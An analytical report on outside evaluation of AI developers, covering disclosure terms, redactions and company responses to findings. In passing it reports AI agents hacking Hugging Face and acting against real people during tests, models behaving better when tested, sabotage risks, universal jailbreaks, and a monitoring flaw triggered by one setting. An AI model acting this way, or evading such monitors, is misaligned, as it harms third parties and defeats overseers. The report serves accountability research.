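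None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which came out in May 2026. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly could start small unauthorised operations, but could not make those operations very hard to shut down. This conclusion is less flattering to the companies than those of the OpenAI reports.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Until they approved the first disclosure in step 3, they could withdraw for any reason without the public learning that they had taken part. This silent exit allowed a company to leave after reading a private report it disliked. If a fifth company had done so, METR could not have told its readers.

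The exit right is more useful to a company than a right to leave at the start, because by step 3 the company knows what METR has found but has not yet committed to letting anyone else know. An agreement could instead end the right before testing begins, so that nervous companies could still back out but could not wait for the result first. METR was running a pilot with no established template, and it may have needed the later deadline to get four competitors to join.

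METR acknowledged that its work relies on "strong working relationships" with companies, and that this affected both the design of the process and its judgement calls. The silent exit was one result. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting conspicuous comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

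The last of these is ordinary editing, if METR describes the reasons accurately, since an evaluator with no relationship to protect would often cut a weak claim too. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a regulator with limited staff would like to know which company to visit first. As with UK AISI's pooled trends report, the public learned about the industry as a whole but rather little about individual companies.

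METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true of access, but METR was not short of money. Its *Updates* record about $71 million in donor commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### The METR–Redwood investigation at OpenAI

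In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but METR used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

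The publication terms were looser in one way than those for the GPT reports and stricter than those for the Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of the engagement at a high level, and it could redact any other non-public information. Since OpenAI held nearly all the evidence, it could have kept most of the findings from being published, but it could not have hidden that an investigation had taken place.

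When OpenAI removed something, it and METR tried to agree on how to describe what was missing. If they had failed to agree on a description of an important redaction, the first page would have included a statement saying so. METR reported no such cases.

The most visible restriction was on quotations. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell the agents' words from METR's. OpenAI also removed some figures about the size of the data.

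OpenAI's comments went beyond redaction. In response, METR corrected the report and edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Two months earlier, METR had said in the GPT-5.6 Sol report that the review had not changed the tone. Edits to emphasis can be harmless, and a long report written quickly will need some, but a reader can't judge them without the earlier draft. METR also disclosed that, while negotiating over the text, it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement calls. It stood by its substantive claims.

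Sharing drafts also improved the evidence. The investigators originally had two days on site. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had compiled the data, and OpenAI invited them back to resolve them. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set. A rule against showing drafts to the company would have protected METR's independence, but METR would have had worse data.

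The scope of an investigation can restrict a report more than redaction does, because investigators cannot publish what they never examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. METR gives the permitted period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to fix the problems. A statement that no important information was redacted does not cover these subjects. Readers know of the exclusions because OpenAI agreed to let METR describe the scope.

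METR has a different role when it reviews Anthropic's own risk reports. METR (2026) read the unredacted report and judged whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

### Four levels of public disclosure

The work at OpenAI was an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure for these assessments. The last column of the table applies them to the invented uplift study.

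| Level | What the public learns | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, including whether an assessment took place | Nothing |
| Statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | The team tested this company's model for biological risk in March |
| Summary report | The scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Novices did better with the model, which the team had for two months without safeguards |
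| Detailed report | The summary, with methods, supporting evidence and unresolved questions | The comparison group's result, the design of the test and the team's doubts about it |

Disclosing only that an assessment took place may mislead people. Charnock and colleagues warn that people could take participation as a sign that the company's practices are adequate. If the hypothetical team found a serious problem but could reveal only the dates of its work, the developer could still mention the outside testing in its advertising.

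An agreement for a summary or detailed report could include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still has the evaluator disclose the purpose and dates. Unlike with a silent exit, the public would know that the company had taken part and that no findings had been published. Such a clause might encourage more companies to volunteer, but the argument against it is that a company would use it to block the findings the public most needs.

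Charnock and colleagues discuss the clause as an option but don't recommend it. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, with guarantees that developers cannot block the findings. The developer would have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, on narrow grounds. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions. The developer would then publish a list of the recommendations it accepted, a timetable for carrying them out and its reasons for rejecting the rest.

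Evaluators and developers will mostly disagree about what counts as narrow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed four grounds for removal: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and confidentiality owed to third parties. Under this rule, a developer could not delete a finding just because it looked bad. The invented team could agree to delete the model's size but refuse to delete the headline. But an alarming headline may cost the developer a large contract, so the developer could call it commercially sensitive. An agreement could prevent this by limiting the commercial category to technical and business information that the developer supplied, which would exclude the evaluator's own results.

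Evaluators and companies also need a way to settle disputes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements alongside the findings. This works for disputes about whether a method was fair, but not for disputes about whether a sentence is secret, because describing the disagreement may reveal what the sentence says. An independent reader with access to both versions of the report could decide those cases.

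The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. As Charnock and colleagues report them, evaluators should:

- keep full editorial control
- disclose and manage relevant conflicts of interest
- avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess
- refuse payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome

METR's work on the three GPT models is a useful test of the conditions, although it was not an embedded assessment. METR met the condition on payments but did not have full editorial control, because OpenAI had to approve the text, regardless of how its staff used that power. METR came much closer to full control with the Frontier Risk Report, although the companies could still remove facts about themselves. The conditions do not settle whether free credits worth hundreds of thousands of dollars are a significant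 commercial tie. Credits are probably less of a worry than a fee, because METR uses them to test the company's models and its staff can't keep them for themselves.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2026

METR had worked inside Anthropic in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents. This was a single engagement at Anthropic's discretion. In September, Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. The evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but committed their companies to very little.

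Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of that month, welcomed the promises but warned that the assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave little weight to the findings in their decisions. The paper proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the company. The public can then ask about a specific claim, even if much of the evidence is confidential.

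On 16 November OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement as offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz called the choice of evaluators good and was glad that OpenAI had acted without being forced to, but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of 12 September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling different commitments, made under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz thought this plausible.

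Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Both pilots were temporary, whereas Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because a company's systems can change soon after a team leaves. Short pilots are a sensible way to find out what goes wrong, provided that longer assessments follow.

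The four agreements also serve different purposes. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If the report is right, the offer is the kind of connection that the Forum's conflict-of-interest rule should make public, even though Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour.

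### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

Apollo has disclosed more about its publication rights than METR could disclose about its own for the GPT reports. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on OpenAI's tests, internal use of models and ability to detect subversion. Each will cover the methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

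Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. METR had a similar right for the Hugging Face investigation, but could explain these only at a high level. Apollo's written ban on removing unfavourable findings goes further than METR's informal understanding with OpenAI in 2025.

Apollo's ability to publish is weakest for information from conversations with employees, which it cannot publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a planned safety test. Apollo can report this if records show that the test is missing. If there are no records, Apollo can report it only if OpenAI formally confirms the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

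The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee may be mistaken and a company should not have to answer for every casual remark. But Charnock and colleagues argue that staff often know things that nobody has written down, and that talking to them is one of the main advantages of working on site. Apollo will also find this unwritten information the hardest to confirm without OpenAI's help. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes the rule less damaging, because readers will learn that something is missing if OpenAI declines to confirm it.

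The table compares these terms with METR's.

| Engagement | What the company may remove | Whether it can stop the findings | What the evaluator may disclose regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's three GPT reports, 2025–26 | By informal understanding, confidential information and intellectual property | Legally yes, if they depend on non-public information | Findings that depend only on public information |
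| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Its own non-public information | No right to approve the report, but it could leave silently beforehand | Conclusions about the industry |
| METR–Redwood investigation, August 2026 | Any non-public information | In effect, most of them | The scope and terms, at a high level |
| Apollo's pilot, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence | Not because they are unfavourable | The conditions and limits of the work |

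Apollo has apparently already used its right to discuss the limits. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Outside researchers told EconoTimes that the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models might act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. EconoTimes is a small outlet and Apollo has yet to publish either report, so it is too early to say how much the restrictions matter.

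## Redactions and what readers are told about them

Most readers of a redacted report have only the published document and whatever its authors tell them about the gaps.

### From an unmarked cut to an outside review

Suppose the invented uplift team writes that it used a particular prompting method to get past the model's safeguards, and that 24 of 40 novices then succeeded. The developer asks the team to remove the method until a fix is ready. The team could publish the sentence in four ways.

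| Form | What appears in the report | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cut | "We got past the safeguards, and 24 of 40 novices succeeded." | Nothing about the cut |
| Visible gap | "We got past the safeguards by [redacted], and 24 of 40 novices succeeded." | That the team removed something, and where |
| Gap with a reason | The same gap, with a footnote: "Removed for public safety, because the method still works." | Why the team says it removed the text |
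| Gap with an outside review | The same gap and footnote, with a statement by somebody who has read the full text | Whether an outsider thinks the cut matters |

The unmarked cut does little harm here because the result is intact. But if the team silently deleted a sentence saying that several of the novices had once worked in a laboratory, readers would overrate the result and have no reason to ask about it.

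When a redaction is visible, readers at least know where to direct their questions. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an "[Appendix redacted]" just before the appendix on model weight security. Readers can tell that an appendix is missing, but not what it is about. They also can't tell how long it is, because the next one starts on the same page. Marking the approximate length of a deletion, as STREAM's sample question does, would show whether a company had cut a paragraph or twenty pages.

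Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since 8 July, the company discloses every redaction in its public risk reports and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". Possible reasons include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Readers can dispute a stated reason, but they can't check it against the redacted text.

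An outside reviewer can tell readers about the redactions in a report that a developer wrote. METR (2025) first did this for an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. METR's redaction statement on its Frontier Risk Report differs because METR wrote that report itself.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In February 2026 Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The report argued that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as hiding a back door in code or distorting safety research. Anthropic explains in the introduction that it removed some text because publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial information without enough benefit to the public.

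According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small METR team saw three kinds of private material:

- the full report, including five passages missing from the public version
- a draft review of the report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team
- answers to more than two dozen questions

METR looked at what kind of material Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were right, and whether the cuts reasonably balanced the company's interests with the public's. It also considered whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

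Anthropic had labelled four redactions "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons". METR accepted the first label overall, but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It thought the fifth label should also have mentioned operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released some information from one of them with little harm. Ordinary readers could not have made these small corrections themselves.

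METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disputed much of Anthropic's argument. It had two main objections. First, a model may recognise an artificial test and behave better than usual, so Anthropic's tests could have missed bad behaviour. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered otherwise and changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

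The five redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic's private answers had more, leading METR to drop three minor objections and downgrade a significant one. The downgraded objection concerned an automated check for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. In its public report, Anthropic says only that the check failed to run on "a small minority" of tasks. METR published the figure (4%) and explained that Anthropic's human review of those tasks had largely reassured it. METR also disclosed that one of Anthropic's sabotage tests had methodological problems. A reviewer can therefore add to the public record as well as vouch for material withheld from it. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included its private answers in the report.

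METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and Anthropic had revised its report by 3 March. In response, METR removed two significant objections, six minor ones and one that it had already settled in correspondence. METR changed its rating for only one of the 15 Anthropic claims it had rated, moving from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.

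METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the review of the original version. This was a good choice, because publishing only the second review would have made the company look more careful than it had been before anyone checked its work.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's review, and because the process was a pilot, it could also veto publication altogether. METR was free to say whether Anthropic had removed anything. It reported one edit, a vaguer description of how training had changed since the previous model, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the original wording. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto.

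### METR's review of the automated-research section

METR's next review concerned one section of Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the section relied heavily on evidence that the company summarised but did not publish. METR received a supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI progress, the questions from a staff survey and details of the follow-up.

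METR could see from the questions how weak the survey was. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Staff read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help rule a danger level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

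METR also found a mistake in Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five people Anthropic contacted again had never directly answered the question. The correct result after the follow-up was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the claim because of other evidence. This included METR's own tests and the lack of credible accounts, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field.

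METR changed little in its updated review. It dropped one significant objection and one minor one because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and to specify that the question had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. It kept its criticisms of the survey's design and of the overall argument. Anthropic again had a veto, and this time removed nothing from the review.

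Anthropic had written an incorrect sentence about private data but had not redacted anything, so a rule that companies must mark their redactions would not have exposed the miscounted answer. Readers of a risk report should therefore look for claims that rest on unpublished evidence as well as for visible gaps.

A reviewer can also miss risks, especially those outside the scope of its review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people chatted with its models to provide feedback. Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its February report. Its new report in August raised the risk rating from very low to low. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on biological and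 chemical weapons, and a redaction notice could not have covered a risk that Anthropic had overlooked.

### What the law lets developers remove

Anthropic adopted these practices voluntarily. California and New York now require some of them for documents that developers must publish by law, such as the transparency report that accompanies a new frontier model.

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It allows a developer to make redactions that are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

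The governor of New York signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk lists the same permitted grounds for redaction as in California, the same duty to describe and justify redactions, and the same five-year retention period.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier text of the New York law that would have required large developers to make their unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general. It would also have required them to commission an annual independent audit and publish a summary with appropriate redactions. The redaction rule in the final version is closer to California's. Both rules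 require developers to keep the full text but don't require them to send it to anyone. An attorney general could presumably demand it during an investigation.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safety measures in general terms. Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make those measures less effective. The Code does not require them to mark what they leave out, so readers can't tell whether a detail was removed because it was sensitive or only to keep the summary short.

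| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What readers learn about a cut | Who has the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Its character and justification | The developer, for five years |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Its character and justification | The developer, for five years |
| EU Code | Voluntary, in use since 2025 | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | The developer and the AI Office |

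The two state laws allow redactions only on listed grounds, which is stricter than Anthropic's policy. The passage that METR called commercially sensitive but not intellectual property might fail California's test if it was not a trade secret either. That test may not apply to the sabotage report, because Anthropic says it addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. Neither state's redaction rule requires developers to show the redacted text to an outsider, so a false justification could go unnoticed unless an investigator or employee exposed it.

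### How much a reviewer's statement is worth

When an outside reviewer checks a company's report, readers rely on the reviewer's judgment that the redactions are harmless instead of the company's. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer would notice an important cut and be willing to say so.

Readers need to know how independent a reviewer is as well as what the reviewer concluded. As an invented example, suppose one report in ten has a cut that would change a careful reader's mind, and a reviewer reports 80% of such cuts and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless ones. If the reviewer finds no problem, the chance that the report has an important cut falls from 10% to about 2%. But if fear of losing access makes the reviewer report only half of the important cuts, the chance after a clean review is between 5% and 6%.

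Reviewers also have to decide what "material" means. METR asked whether the redacted text was material to its disagreements with Anthropic. This leaves out redactions that persuaded the reviewer to agree, and readers have just as much need to know when hidden evidence is the main reason a reviewer accepts a company's conclusion. METR partly dealt with this by marking the places where private information had changed its mind. Its May review was clearer still, because it said what METR would have concluded from the report's evidence alone. A reviewer could routinely test for this by having one team assess the public version before a second team reads the full one, and publishing any difference between their conclusions.

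The company also controls much of what a reviewer sees. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the employees who changed their survey answers, but it had received only summaries of the conversations with them. Even a reviewer that has read every redacted passage and can judge whether the passages matter may be unable to judge whether the evidence behind them is sound.

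### Proposed remedies

Anthropic's current policy would fix some of these problems. In a full external review, the reviewer gets the whole report, apart from cuts needed to obey the law or protect the company's legal rights. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. These terms are better than METR's in the spring, when Anthropic could veto the whole text.

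The policy requires such a review only if two conditions hold. The first is that the report covers a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that has contributed to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The second is that the redactions are so significant that an outside researcher could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (the body that elects most of the board) decide whether the second condition holds. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object, which is a useful check, although they work for the company.

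The trust can also request a review when the policy does not require one, under a power Anthropic (2026) added in April. The trust had not used this power for the August risk report, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least do so next time. For that report, Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes and criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. The review suggested publishing a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left the incident out. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but this one raised a specific objection that outsiders can now pursue.

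Brundage and colleagues propose a more general remedy. They want professional auditors to check developers' safety and security claims using private information, and to tell readers how thorough each check was. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express this:

| Level | What it means | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, which relies heavily on what the company supplies | A baseline for frontier AI |
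| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on company statements, and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, but not yet feasible | Research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company; also not yet feasible | Research and pilots |

A redaction statement would be easier to interpret if it came with an assurance level. At AAL-1, "nothing important is missing" means that the auditor found no important omissions, judging by what the company supplied. At AAL-4, it would also mean that the company could not have hidden anything important from the auditor. METR's two reviews look closer to AAL-1, since they relied on Anthropic's documents and answers and each covered a limited set of risks.

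The published version of an audit could still have redactions, but the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and AI companies. Findings would also expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain auditing work from such a system.

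This leaves open who checks the auditor's judgement about what is material. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If it could also read unredacted reports, it could recheck a sample of redactions each year and publish how often it disagreed with the auditor, giving readers a track record by which to judge the auditor.

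## What discretion gains and what it costs in credibility

The usual defence of letting a company control what its evaluators publish has three premises:

1. Developers share more when they control disclosure.
2. Evaluators with more access produce better findings.
3. Developers fix the problems that evaluators report to them privately.

If all three premises are true, a discreet evaluator may do more good than an outspoken one, even if the public never reads its work. Good evidence for one premise does little to support the other two, so each needs to be tested separately.

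### Whether control over disclosure buys access

As long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid the bad publicity and lawsuits that might follow from one by keeping evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues warn that fewer developers could take part as a result, or that they could allow shallower access. The legal worry has some basis, since a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

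No one seems to have properly tested whether developers share more with evaluators who accept limits on publication, by offering similar developers different terms and comparing what they shared. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, recorded OpenAI's terms as of November 2025 in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Evaluators could freely publish tests of released models but needed approval to publish work done before release. This fits the idea that developers trade access for discretion, since OpenAI asked for control where it was offering early access. But OpenAI may also have asked for control because most of the confidential information concerns unreleased models.

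Other cases suggest that developers will accept less than full control over publication. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the text, though they could withdraw without this being disclosed. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim of very low risk. METR published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September and lists it as a partnership, so the criticism had not ended their relationship.

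In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its cyber tests, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the developers. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic replied that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more. A polite statement is easy to make, and the institute shared the embarrassment because it had given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. A government may also be harder to refuse than a nonprofit.

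Even where discretion increases access, it may increase the wrong kind, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, developers may be keener to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. The first premise is plausible in the weak form that developers want some control, especially over secrets and timing. There is little evidence that they would refuse evaluators who insisted on publishing their own conclusions.

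### What government testers found with private access

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI and UK AISI had tested their systems in private.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but then got past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

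In the second project, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

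Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the institutes found several ways to disguise a harmful request, including "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many requests. Anthropic concluded that deeper access had led to more sophisticated discoveries. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* likewise credits access to the companies' non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

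The companies and the institutes had reasons to praise the arrangement, and no team with ordinary access served as a comparison. CAISI found the two flaws while testing a public product, so an outsider might have found them too, though early access had taught the team how the system worked. Access can also make a weakness look easier to exploit than it is. OpenAI noted that a real attacker could not read the monitors' reasoning and would probably have lost their account while developing an attack.

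METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 are a clearer example. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's system to misclassify its internal agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and testing through a public account would not have revealed it.

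Access should also reduce false alarms, as Charnock and colleagues argued in January, because it gives evaluators the time and information to rerun a strange result. Apollo Research (2026) adds that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, lists other advantages of independent outsiders: a larger pool of researchers, wider coverage, freedom from conflicts of interest and a faster response to new problems. Anthropic similarly said that its public bounty programmes bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams find the complicated flaws. The second premise is the best supported of the three, but it is about access, since CAISI's attack would have worked just as well if CAISI had been free to publish it after the fix.

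### Whether developers fix what they learn privately

Private reporting can lead to quick and substantial repairs. OpenAI fixed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. In response to UK AISI's reports, it changed the product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers. After one of the jailbreaks, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one attack.

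It is hard to say how often private warnings lead to fixes. UK AISI's statement, and CAISI's two weeks later, referred readers to the companies' two posts for details. OpenAI wrote that "some" of UK AISI's reports had led to each kind of fix but did not say how many problems remained. It also relayed UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. A developer that had ignored a private warning would have had no reason to write such a post.

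The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study published on 18 November 2026, tried to count companies' responses. It narrowed the evidence in stages:

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
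| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a documented company response | 25 |

A mitigation counted as a response only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company had publicly attributed it to the finding. By that standard, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) had no response. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had influenced policy, but only one case involved binding action.

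A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Readers can't tell from public evidence whether this happened. Some findings may also have been impossible to fix, since a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

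The study sampled published reports, so a flaw that CAISI disclosed only to OpenAI would not be in it. The 86% figure therefore can't refute the third premise, which is about private findings. It is a bigger problem for the view that publication makes companies act. The sample also depends on evaluators naming the models they test, because nobody can follow up results about anonymous models, such as those in UK AISI's first technical report.

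Having someone other than the company record private fixes would be one way to check them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies document what they did about each problem and why. The verifier would retest the system and check that the fix had not caused new problems. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, while anonymous, combined findings would be shared more widely. Such records could eventually show outsiders the rate of private fixes without disclosing the flaws.

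### The case for openness and the FrontierMath dispute

Supporters of openness argue that publication lets outsiders check the work, exposes mistakes, and allows the public to press companies to act. The Belfer results cast some doubt on how well public pressure works. A dispute over a mathematics test is better evidence for the other two claims, and it also shows that concealment can damage the credibility of a result that may have been sound.

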